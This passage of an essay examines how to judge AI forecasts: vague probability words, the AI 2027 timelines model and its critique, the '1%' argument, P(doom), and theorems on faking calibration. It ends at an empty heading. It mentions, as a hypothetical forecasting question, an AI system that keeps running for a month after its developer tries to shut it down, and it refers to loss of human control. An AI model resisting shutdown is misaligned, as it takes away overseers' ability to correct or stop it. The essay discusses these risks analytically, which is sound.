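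Even a forecast with a date can be hard to score if people read its words differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the work, meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to the wording, what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Andrew and Michael Mauboussin later surveyed about 1,700 people for *Harvard Business Review* and found a similar spread for "real possibility". The UN's climate panel defines "very likely" as a chance of at least 90%, but David Budescu and colleagues found that readers typically took it to mean much less, even with the definitions to hand. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers were printed beside the words.

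The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks advanced AI is very dangerous, makes one fairly precise forecast and one vague one in the same paragraph of *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He puts the chance that an AI able to take over AI research arrives in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", which most readers will take to mean about 40%. He then writes that it would be "surprising to me but not shocking" if nothing close to such an AI existed by the end of 2028 and nobody had tried to slow down. One reader could take that as a 10% chance and another as 30%, and they would draw different lessons if it happened.

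A speaker who avoids being wrong in this way also gives up any credit for being right. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a commentator understands AI, and the commentator predicts a specific event by a specific date. Suppose also that people who understand AI get such predictions right 70% of the time, compared with 35% for people who don't. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 70/35, or 2, and the reader's estimate should rise to 67%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 30/65 and the estimate should fall to 32%.

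Now suppose she says only that AI "could improve dramatically next year, though there may be setbacks". That will be true whatever happens, and would be just as true if someone who knew nothing had said it. The ratio is 100/100, or 1, so the estimate stays at 50%.

### Two slogans, rewritten

"AI will soon transform everything" and "AI progress is hitting a wall" are both untestable as worded. The table restates each as a testable prediction, with invented probabilities.

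| | "AI will soon transform everything" | "AI progress is hitting a wall" |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | US output per hour worked | Best score by a public model on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Threshold | Average growth of at least 5% a year | A rise of less than 5 points |
| Period | 2028 to 2030 | Calendar year 2027 |
| Who settles it | US Bureau of Labor Statistics, figures available on 30 June 2031 | Epoch AI, figures available on 31 January 2028 |
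| Stated chance | 60% | 70% |

American output per hour has grown by roughly 2% a year since the Second World War, so 5% for three years running would be extraordinary. The Epoch index combines many tests of AI models into one scale. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the index's growth at about 15 points a year, so a rise of less than 5 points in a year would mean progress had slowed to under a third of that pace.

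Both rewritten claims could come true, even though the slogans sound like opposites. Models might stall in 2027 while businesses spend the following years learning to use the ones they already have. Someone who says that AI will transform everything may also object that she meant politics or friendship, not output per hour. That objection is reasonable if she makes it now and names another measure, but it would be an excuse if she first made it in 2031.

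Choosing a measure in advance is hard even for people who want to be tested. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, included a forecast of how prominent AI would become in a particular public survey. In August 2026 the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) called this its biggest predictive error, because the survey had shown no progress. The update also said that AI did seem much more prominent than a year before, and raised the question of whether another measure would have been better. A commenter trusted the survey more, on the grounds that forecasters mostly hear from people who already care about AI. One of the forecasters agreed that people with no other information should trust the survey over his group's impressions. If *AI 2027* had predicted only that the public would "wake up to AI", the forecast would have been too vague for the survey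 to count against it.

### The *AI 2027* timelines model

Numbers can also be for show. *AI 2027* tells a month-by-month story in which AI systems become superhuman at coding in early 2027 and superintelligent by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and others published it with five research appendices and code that simulated when superhuman coders would arrive. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks.

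A pseudonymous computational physicist went through the code. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected most to the shape of one curve. The simpler of the group's two methods used measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates an AI system's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the system can complete with a given success rate. The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, which would first double in 4.5 months. In a scenario that the forecasters thought about 40% likely, each doubling then took 10% less time than the one before. Adding up all the doublings gives

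$$4.5 + 4.5(0.9) + 4.5(0.9)^2 + \dots = \frac{4.5}{1 - 0.9} = 45 \text{ months}$$

After 45 months the horizon is infinite, whatever its starting value. A system that could manage only a nanosecond's work in 2025 would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. When a Reddit user started the full simulation at 15 nanoseconds, the median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

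METR's data weren't enough to justify choosing this curve over others. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the 11 data points, and they matched the data almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached a horizon of a few months.

Other objections were about differences between the group's written claims and its code. The write-up of the second method described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had estimated themselves instead. One forecaster's most likely dates fell outside the range the curve implied. The group had also publicised a graph that its model had not produced. When run backwards, the model implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although one of its authors thought that AI tools had sped up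 algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

The critique had errors too. titotal called the account of RE-Bench a falsehood, but withdrew the word and apologised after finding the forecasters' dates in one of its tables. titotal still maintained that the account misled readers.

The AI Futures Project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* rejects most of the objections but admits several mistakes. Fixing one bug would have delayed the median date by nine months. With all the corrections, including Johnson's and a few of the group's own, the simpler method's median under Lifland's assumptions moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

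The group decided that it should have given the accelerating curve more weight. It argues that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. This gives some reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't support the specific assumptions that each doubling takes 10% less time or that the acceleration starts at a horizon of 15 minutes.

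The two sides disagree more deeply about whether such a model is worth having. titotal thinks people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it, and should look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replies that people can't avoid forecasting. Someone deciding whether to go to law school acts on some guess about when AI will change the profession, even if she never states it. He adds that "extreme uncertainty" doesn't settle what to do, because someone who spread the arrival of advanced AI evenly over the next thousand years would plan very differently from someone who took AI companies' short forecasts seriously. Lifland is right about that, but his argument only justifies publishing rough numbers, and a curve with month-by-month dates looks much more precise than a rough estimate.

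### What critics could check

In his first reply to the critique, Lifland wrote that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a "serious possibility", the same phrase whose meaning Kent's analysts had disagreed about. This time readers didn't have to guess what it meant, because the group had published probabilities.

Readers could run the AI 2027 timelines model themselves. *The practical value of flawed models* describes having set the chance of the accelerating curve to about zero before titotal's critique appeared, because the curve looked suspicious. Others could find the bug, notice that the code ignored the RE-Bench curve, and compare the past the model implied with what the forecasters believed had happened. If the forecasters had written only that superhuman coders "could arrive within a few years", they would have had nothing to correct. On the podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI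 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland describes a trade-off in which vague claims are more likely to be true but detailed ones give people specific hypotheses to consider. Mowshowitz says in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that the way to get criticism this good is to post a wrong answer at length and then listen.

The group had also published an "all things considered" version of the forecast, which it adjusted by judgement for politics and the economy. It didn't explain the adjustment, so titotal had nothing to examine and left that version alone.

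Very few of the website's visitors can have checked any of this. The rest saw graphs, appendices and a date, and titotal worries that a casual reader would assume the forecast was rigorous. Readers who couldn't follow the code benefited from its release only if they later heard what the critics had found.

titotal took a smaller risk. The critique proposes no rival model, on the grounds that precise yearly forecasts would breed overconfidence. Nobody needs a rival forecast to find a bug, so this doesn't weaken the objections. But titotal also professes confidence that there will be no "diamondoid bacteria", a hypothetical kind of microscopic machine, "anytime soon". With no date, that prediction is as safe from failure as any slogan about AI transforming everything.

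### How the forecasts have moved

The group has since changed both its model and the events it forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerns the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. So the dates in the table are not all directly comparable.

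| Forecast made | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Median August 2027 (simpler method, Lifland's assumptions) |
| 2025, after corrections | Superhuman coder | Median November 2029 (same method) |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
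| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the authors) |

The group moved its forecasts later and then earlier, and gave reasons each time. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and later raised that figure to 75%. The group has also put numbers on some of its hedges. In August, Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident, and used 60% instead.

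The November change came mainly from a METR report on Anthropic, a leading AI company. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that the use of AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which puts this acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. This counts heavily against the August model, as the group acknowledges, and they try to work out what went wrong. A forecaster who had said only that progress "may well accelerate" in August could now claim to have been right.

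Outsiders can check the arithmetic of this update better than its main input. *前OpenAI研究员改口*, on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports METR's central estimate that the growth of Anthropic's test scores had increased 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the increase, but its public report omits the evidence for this. METR then put AI's share of the current speed-up at about 80%, which it called a guess.

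None of this shows that the 2025 model was sound, because a model with a bug can still predict a date close to the right one. But titotal was at first happy to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail, and that expectation looks much less justified now than it did in June 2025.

### The 1% argument

A low probability can protect a claim from being tested as effectively as a vague word can, because someone who gives an event a 1% chance won't look wrong if it doesn't happen. It can also support drastic conclusions. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000.

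The philosopher David Thorstad objects to how some people arrive at the 1%. *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (Thorstad, 2025) is about longtermism, the view that the long-run future should dominate many of our decisions. His main example is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that humanity faces a high risk of extinction now but will be extremely safe for a million years or more if it survives the next few centuries. Thorstad thinks this is implausible and poorly supported. Some of its defenders reply that it needs only a small chance of being true because the stakes are so large, a reply he calls the nontrivial probability gambit.

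His first complaint is that anyone can use the gambit. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. That would be terrible, but nobody should give it a 1% chance, and he would happily go below $10^{-100}$. Incompatible stories about the future can't all be likely, so most of them must have tiny probabilities, and anyone who gives their own story a 1% chance has to argue for it. The time of perils also combines several strong claims, about present danger, a steep fall in risk and lasting safety. Repeating the gambit also makes an argument much less likely to work. If it needs three independent claims to be true, each with a 1% chance, it has one chance in a million.

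The best reply is from Richard Yetter-Chappell, the philosopher whose post Thorstad quotes. He says in the comments that his 1% was only an illustration, and that he was correcting a mistake in one of Thorstad's papers. Thorstad had questioned the importance of preventing extinction on the grounds that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false". That doesn't follow, because a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being true is also "probably false". Yetter-Chappell had also allowed for opposite scenarios that cancel each other out, but he finds the time of perils far more credible than the time of carols, and that is the claim a critic would need to dispute.

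Yetter-Chappell's logic is right, so a sceptic who calls AI extinction "unproven" or "speculative" has not answered someone who puts the probability at 1%. But he gives no reason to choose 1% over one in a million, and says he wasn't trying to persuade people who start from a negligible figure. Some people argue at length for their numbers on AI, and Thorstad's objection doesn't apply to them. It applies to the commentator who says "surely it's at least 1%" and moves straight on to what governments must do. Her figure sounds humble, so an audience may credit her with modesty just where she most needs an argument. A sceptic who says "surely it's negligible" also needs to argue for that figure.

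### When a P(doom) is informative

Two people who both give a P(doom) of 20% may mean different things by it. One may mean that AI will kill everyone by 2035 if governments do nothing, while the other may mean that humans will permanently lose control at some point this century, even with the laws she expects. Mowshowitz lists six events that people have in mind when they discuss AI timelines, from the building of a certain kind of system to the death of every human. This ambiguity affects professional forecasters too. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of its members had been assuming that nobody would.

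A P(doom) is informative only if the speaker says what event she means, by when and under what conditions. It is more informative if she also breaks it into parts. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance of superhuman AI by 2040, a 40% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that this kills everyone. Multiplying these gives 14%. A listener who thinks the 40% is far too high or too low then knows where they disagree.

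Readers can also ask what would change a stated probability of catastrophe, and check whether the answers are consistent. For example, a researcher might put the probability at 20% and think a safety method has an even chance of working on next year's models. If success would lower her estimate to 10%, failure must raise it to 30%, because the two must average 20%. If she says that failure would leave her at 20%, either she hasn't thought it through or the figure isn't connected to her beliefs about the method. Readers can make this check before anyone knows whether a catastrophe will happen. It also shows what is wrong with a literal 0% or 100%, which no evidence could change. Most people who give such figures are probably rounding, but then they should be able to say what they rounded from.

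When someone gives a P(doom) without saying what would change it, the number mainly shows which camp she belongs to. She can pick up "about 20%" or "basically zero" from the people around her and repeat it for years, however much AI changes. Listeners can guess which laws she supports, but they learn almost nothing about the danger. They learn more from a commentator who refuses to give a number but says which discoveries would make her support or oppose a halt to AI development.

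## Can a good forecasting record be faked?

Readers can score commentators' smaller predictions, though not yet their P(doom). Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence a novice can have about an expert. But forecasters want good records, and some ways of getting one require little or no knowledge of the subject.

People usually judge a set of probabilities by its calibration and its *Brier score*. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply. The Brier score is the average squared gap between her probabilities and the outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

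Suppose two forecasters, A and B, give probabilities for the same ten events, and three of the events happen. A says 30% every time. B says 60% for five events, of which three happen, and 0% for the other five, of which none happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores differ:

$$\text{A: } \frac{3(0.3-1)^2 + 7(0.3-0)^2}{10} = 0.21 \qquad \text{B: } \frac{3(0.6-1)^2 + 2(0.6-0)^2 + 5(0-0)^2}{10} = 0.12$$

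A only needs to know that about three in ten events of this kind happen, while B can also tell which five have a real chance of happening. Calibration alone therefore doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything about particular events, but B gets a better Brier score for telling them apart.

Forecasters can even improve their calibration with a statistical correction after estimating the probabilities. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of AI systems that compete in forecasting tournaments, reports that a standard correction improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The correction adjusts new probabilities based on how earlier ones turned out, without using any information about the events themselves. There is nothing wrong with this, since it improves the forecasts, but good calibration is then weaker evidence of the forecaster's own judgement.

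### Passing a calibration test in ignorance

In 1998 the economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the process behind the events, even how common they are. She can choose her forecasts partly at random so that, whatever happens, they will almost certainly be calibrated in the long run, to any precision she likes.

Pomatto's *Calibration and Approachability* gives a version simple enough to follow by hand. Each day a forecaster states the chance of rain, and she may say only 25% or 75%. The test is lenient because the forecasts are so coarse. She passes if it rains on at most half of the days when she says 25% and on at least half of the days when she says 75%.

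The forecaster keeps two error totals, one for days when she gives a 25% chance of rain and one for days when she gives 75%. On 25% days, rain adds half a point to the total and dry weather subtracts half a point. On 75% days, the scoring is reversed. She passes if neither total becomes large compared with the number of days.

If either total is zero or below, she uses the forecast it belongs to, because one bad day can't do much harm. If both are above zero, she picks at random, with a higher chance of picking the forecast with the smaller error. For example, if the total is 2 for the 25% forecast and 4 for the 75% forecast, she has a two-thirds chance of saying 25% and a one-third chance of saying 75%.

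With these odds, rain and dry weather have the same average effect on the sum of the squares of her two totals, which is now 20. If it rains, there is a two-thirds chance that the first total rises to 2.5 and a one-third chance that the second falls to 3.5, so the sum averages 20.25. If it stays dry, the first total may fall to 1.5 or the second may rise to 4.5, and the average is again 20.25. A total below zero can't make her fail, so it can count as zero in this sum. The sum then grows by at most a quarter of a point a day on average, whatever the weather. After 10,000 days it averages no more than 2,500, so her totals will typically be no higher than about 50, which is 0.5% of the days. That percentage shrinks the longer she continues.

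She has to randomise because an opponent who could see each forecast before choosing the weather would make it rain whenever she said 25%. Foster and Vohra's theorem covers opponents who know her method and all her past forecasts, but not today's random draw. Their full result also allows finer forecasts, such as in steps of ten percentage points, using a more elaborate version of the same bookkeeping.

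Forecasts made this way can be useless. Suppose it rains every other day, starting on the first day, and the forecaster begins by saying 75%. Under the rule, she will say 75% every day. She passes the lenient test, but her Brier score is about 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50% every day. Anyone who noticed the pattern would get a perfect score of 0.

### Other tests with the same weakness

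Forecasters can also game tests other than calibration. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys a series of results in which a forecaster who knows only how she will be judged, and nothing about the events, can pass. These results assume that the test would probably pass anyone who reported the true probabilities, whatever those were.

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that if a test of a forecaster's record gives its verdict after a fixed number of events and passes real experts at least 95% of the time, an ignorant forecaster can pass it almost 95% of the time. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended this in 2008 to tests with no fixed deadline, as long as anyone who fails does so at some finite point. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) showed that even an infinitely long record doesn't prevent this if the tester looks only at the outcomes and the forecasts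 made along the way. The theorem excludes some tests that exist only in abstract set theory and that nobody could carry out.

Sandroni's proof treats testing as a game between the forecaster and nature. If the forecaster knew which process nature had chosen, she could pass the test by reporting it. Under suitable conditions, a minimax theorem then implies that she can do nearly as well without knowing, by choosing her reports at random with the right probabilities. The proof doesn't give those probabilities, and Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, stress that these results are conceptual and don't show how to construct the cheating strategy in practice.

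A strategy for faking a good record is sometimes easy to find. In *Testable Forecasts*, Pomatto (2019) considers a test that compares a forecaster with a benchmark. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no events and the benchmark treats each as a fair coin toss. The forecaster passes if the sequence of answers that occurs was more probable on her theory than on the benchmark. She can pick one of the 1,024 possible sequences at random, declare it impossible and spread its probability over the rest. Every other sequence is then slightly more probable on her theory than on the benchmark, so she fails only if the sequence she ruled out occurs. She has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of passing without knowing anything about the events.

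### How an expert can blur what she knows

Informed forecasters can also pass a calibration test while holding back some of what they know. Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study an expert who knows the true probabilities and wants to influence what her audience does. They assume that events follow a stable pattern in the long run, that the audience takes her forecasts at face value as long as she stays calibrated, and that failing the test would hurt her badly.

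Under these conditions she can replace her truthful forecasts with any *mean-preserving contraction* of them. She can pool truthful forecasts into their average, in whatever proportions she likes, which makes her forecasts less spread out but keeps their overall average the same. Half of B's truthful forecasts are 60% and half are 0%, so she could pool them all, say 30% every time, and produce A's record exactly. Over a longer run she could also pool them partially. If she swapped the labels on a random fifth of the events in each group, she could say 48% for one group and 12% for the other and still be calibrated. But she can't make her forecasts more extreme. If she said 90% instead of 60%, readers would eventually notice that only three-fifths of those events happened.

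Suppose the ten events are dangerous faults in ten AI models, and an official inspects any model that B says has at least a 25% chance of a fault. If B forecasts honestly, he inspects five models, but if she says 30% for every model, he inspects all ten. If he inspects only at 50% or more, her honest forecasts still lead to five inspections, but the blurred ones lead to none. An alarmed expert could therefore use the same blurred forecasts to get more inspections that a dismissive expert uses to prevent them, and both would be perfectly calibrated.

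In Jain and Perchet's example, a financial website knows each day that the chance of a good market is either 5% or 95%. It does best by announcing 15% or 85%, because vaguer forecasts keep users on the site longer. It keeps these forecasts calibrated by swapping them on one day in nine, announcing 85% when the chance is 5%, or 15% when the chance is 95%.

Calibration gives the official some protection. Jain and Perchet show that someone who acts on calibrated forecasts does at least as well in the long run as he would by always taking the same action. The blurred forecasts therefore leave him no worse off than always inspecting or never inspecting, though B's honest forecasts would have been better. The blurring also worsens B's Brier score from 0.12 to 0.21, but the official can't know that 0.12 was possible if he has never seen a better forecaster predict the same events.

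### Ways to catch a faker

Each way around these results requires something that an ordinary calibration test doesn't. In *A Nonmanipulable Test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) ask the forecaster for her whole theory in advance, including what she would predict after events that never happen. This lets them construct a test that real experts pass and that no random strategy is sure to pass.

Pomatto's slides illustrate the idea with swans. For any theory, there is some number of white swans for which the theory gives almost no chance of seeing that many at the start and a black one later. The tester works out that number for the forecaster's theory and rejects the theory if the first black swan appears after that many white ones. A real expert will almost never fail. An ignorant forecaster who draws her theory at random may pass, but if the first black swan comes after a million white ones,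 she may fail with nearly any theory she could have drawn.

The guarantee is limited, because Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that a faker is likely to fail. They prove that for any given faker there are sequences on which she fails, and that these are numerous in a topological sense. They think the test would deter a faker who judged her prospects by the worst case, but might not deter a more hopeful one. Few commentators provide anything like a complete theory either. The code for *AI 2027* came closer than most, because titotal and others could run it backwards or from absurd starting points and see what it implied about situations that never occurred.

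A rival's forecasts can also expose a faked record. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) propose *cross-calibration*, which checks each expert's forecasts separately for every combination of the experts' forecasts. If one expert repeatedly puts the chance of rising unemployment at 40% when another puts it at 30%, the frequency of rising unemployment on those occasions can't match both forecasts. A would fail this test if the pattern in the ten events continued, because three-fifths of the events happened when she said 30% and B said 60%, and none happened when she said 30% and B said 0%. B would fail in the same way if she blurred her forecasts and an honest rival didn't.

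Feinberg and Stewart prove that a real expert passes their cross-calibration test whatever her rivals do, and that a fake tested alongside her fails for all but a topologically small set of processes. The result about fakes requires a real expert among those tested. Without one, a stricter version of the test almost never passes two fakes together, but it also fails some real experts. Cross-calibration can't distinguish between forecasters whose forecasts agree.

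Other solutions assume something about the world. If everybody accepts that an event has the same fixed chance each time, as with a biased coin, the tester can ask the forecaster for that chance and compare it with the long-run frequency. A guesser will almost certainly be wrong. Sandroni and Shmaya also consider a broader assumption, that the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. They construct a test that works under this assumption, but only with an infinite record. An ignorant forecaster can still pass if the record is finite, however long it is.

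Pomatto (2019) identified which assumptions make it possible to distinguish informed forecasters from ignorant ones in finite time. He imagines an outsider who knows only the assumption and predicts by averaging over all the processes it permits. A reliable test exists exactly when some such average differs greatly from every permitted process. An ignorant forecaster would want to average as the outsider does, but the rules make her commit to one permitted process. The best tests check whether her forecasts beat the outsider's.

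A tester can also make an assumption about how common different probabilities are. *An informational Ponzi-scheme* (Silva, 2020) gives an example in which a forecaster passes if it rains after she gives a chance of at least 50%, or stays dry after she gives a lower one. On days when the true chance is exactly 50%, an expert does no better than a guesser, so a tester who considers only the worst case would call the test worthless. But if every chance between 0% and 100% is equally common, the expert passes 75% of the time and the guesser 50%. The expert would then be about 58 times as likely as the guesser to pass ten times in a row.

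Silva also shows that a well-connected fake can survive even this scrutiny. He was thinking of the oracle at Delphi, whose priests heard news from the powerful people who came for advice. Each visitor brings information, which improves the next prediction, which attracts more visitors. Under certain conditions, the fake's predictions never expose her, because they are as good as a real expert's. An AI commentator could build an excellent record in the same way if friends at the leading companies told her about upcoming releases. Her forecasts would deserve some trust, but mainly on subjects her friends know about, which don't include whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

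Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, define an expert as someone who can find things out, and design a contract for her. For example (the sums are invented), anyone who accepts the contract might receive $45, say which of two outcomes is less likely, and pay $100 if that outcome occurs. A charlatan who thinks the outcomes are equally likely expects to lose $5, so she declines. In one of the paper's examples, an expert can run a pilot study that cuts her chance of paying the $100 from 50% to 37.5%. If the study costs $5, she expects to make $2.50, so she accepts.

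This assumes that experts can always learn enough, at a cost the tester can estimate in advance, and that they care only about their average winnings. The contract deters only charlatans who realise how little they know. A charlatan who believes for no good reason that an outcome has just a 25% chance expects to make $20 and will sign. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter every charlatan, so the most overconfident commentators may be the hardest to keep out.

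### Short records and chosen questions

The theorems about faking calibration mostly concern long runs of forecasts, but public records on AI are short. Each annual edition of the State of AI Report, a review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the coming year, and 69 had been graded by 2026. With so few questions, a faker can succeed by luck, without Foster and Vohra's method. If 100 pundits toss coins to answer five yes-or-no questions about AI, about three of them will get every answer right.

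The report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. It deserves praise for publishing its misses. But readers can't judge how good the forecasters are from this rate, because 48% would be excellent for long shots and poor for near-certainties, and the report chooses its own questions.

Picking easy questions is perhaps the simplest way to improve a forecasting score. Suppose a forecaster says 50% on ten hard questions about AI and five of the events happen, giving her a Brier score of 0.25. She then adds 40 questions with obvious answers, such as whether any company will release a new language model next year, and correctly says 100% each time. Her average improves to 0.05 and she remains calibrated. A writer worried about AI can pad his record by predicting that models' test scores will rise, and a sceptic can do so by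 predicting that chatbots will still make silly mistakes. To compare them fairly, readers need their answers to the same questions.

A forecaster's score depends partly on when they answered. In early 2026, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people on a survey run by the AI Digest. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced a model called o3, which raised the best score on one hard mathematics test from 2% to 24% and made forecasting easier for anyone who answered later. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks Kokotajlo 41st out of 413 overall, but 8th of the 138 who answered before o3 was announced. Two of his colleagues came 10th and 16th. These ranks cover only staff who agreed to be named, so readers can't tell whether others did worse.

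### Deleted and reinterpreted forecasts

A forecaster can also make her record look better after she knows the results. If ten of her 20 predictions come true and she deletes five of the failures, readers see ten successes out of 15. Archived copies can reveal the deletions, but they help less when she keeps a prediction's wording and later reinterprets what it meant.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows how much a forecasting record can depend on one interpretation, even when the forecaster is candid. In January its writer gave AI an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. One of the harder tasks was to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. By mid-August AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, but people objected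 that the systems couldn't yet write up the work well enough unaided. She called the prediction ambiguous, though "beaten in spirit".

If AI manages all five easier tasks and none of the harder ones by December, her Brier score would be 0.04. Counting the mathematics paper as a success would raise it to 0.10, which is worse, so in this case she had no obvious reason to favour the generous reading of what AI had done. The two AI models that helped her with the grading also gave different answers on whether AI could yet organise a child's birthday party.

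The AI Futures Project faced similar choices when it regraded *AI 2027* in August. It found that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the group dropped some old predictions from the comparison, including those about test scores in mid-2025, and left out one about Chinese computing power because there was too little data. The group disclosed all this, so readers can ask how the changes affected the estimate.

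The group also decided that its forecasts would now apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This condition is a reasonable way to separate a technical question from a political one. But if governments intervene and the milestones come late, the forecasts won't count as wrong. If nobody is sure how much the intervention mattered, we may never know whether the forecasts were right.

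One safeguard is to fix the grading rules in advance. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner on the future of AI, states beforehand what evidence would reverse each verdict. Another is to ensure that graders have no stake in the result. Lifland decided how to resolve and score the questions in the AI Digest survey, so he committed to keeping his name off the leaderboard.

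### What forecasters got right about 2025

The survey avoids the worst problems of private records because everyone answered the same questions and the organisers published the results. The table shows some of the median forecasts for the end of 2025. The starting figures predate o3.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
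| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted the results of most tests of AI ability well, but did much worse on money and public opinion. They were not very representative of the debate, since three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to something like human extinction. Half expected such machines by 2030, yet the forecasters underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half.

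The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. Three ratings went up, after median forecasts of 60%, 30% and 65%. That gives a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% each time. The fourth question, on persuasion, had a median forecast of 40%, but nobody could score it because OpenAI dropped the category. A "no" would have brought the overall score down to 0.23, better than forecasting 50% each time, and a "yes" would have raised it to 0.28.

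### From test scores to catastrophe

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well in the survey as people who expected them later. The second group scored slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance, so a year of results gives almost no reason to trust one group over the other. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about how fast test scores will rise and still disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland expects advanced AI fairly soon, while Ege Erdil, one of the critics of "unfalsifiable stories", has argued that it is decades away, partly because he thinks the tests are a weaker guide to progress towards it.

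The same problem arises over longer periods. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict threats to humanity. Some had excellent forecasting records, and others were experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear war. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute says it hopes that questions resolving by 2030 will show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on extinction. Even if they do, readers will have to decide whether skill at forecasting five to eight years ahead carries over to predicting extinction.

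The Planned Obsolescence writer judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but she didn't think this should automatically raise her estimates for much more extreme developments. She had chosen the milestone tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. A sceptic whose predictions about this year's models come true should be equally careful about treating that as support for a P(doom) near zero.

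Readers could learn more from forecasting records if the two camps forecast events that they disagree about and that are connected to catastrophe. Suppose a worried researcher gives a 35% chance, and a sceptic 5%, that before the end of 2028 an AI system will keep running for a month after its developer tries to shut it down. A reader who began by trusting both equally should place about 88% of her trust in the worried researcher if this happens and 41% if it doesn't. She would still have to decide how much a month-long escape should change her estimate of the chance that an AI system kills everybody.

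## Which markers are hard to fake?

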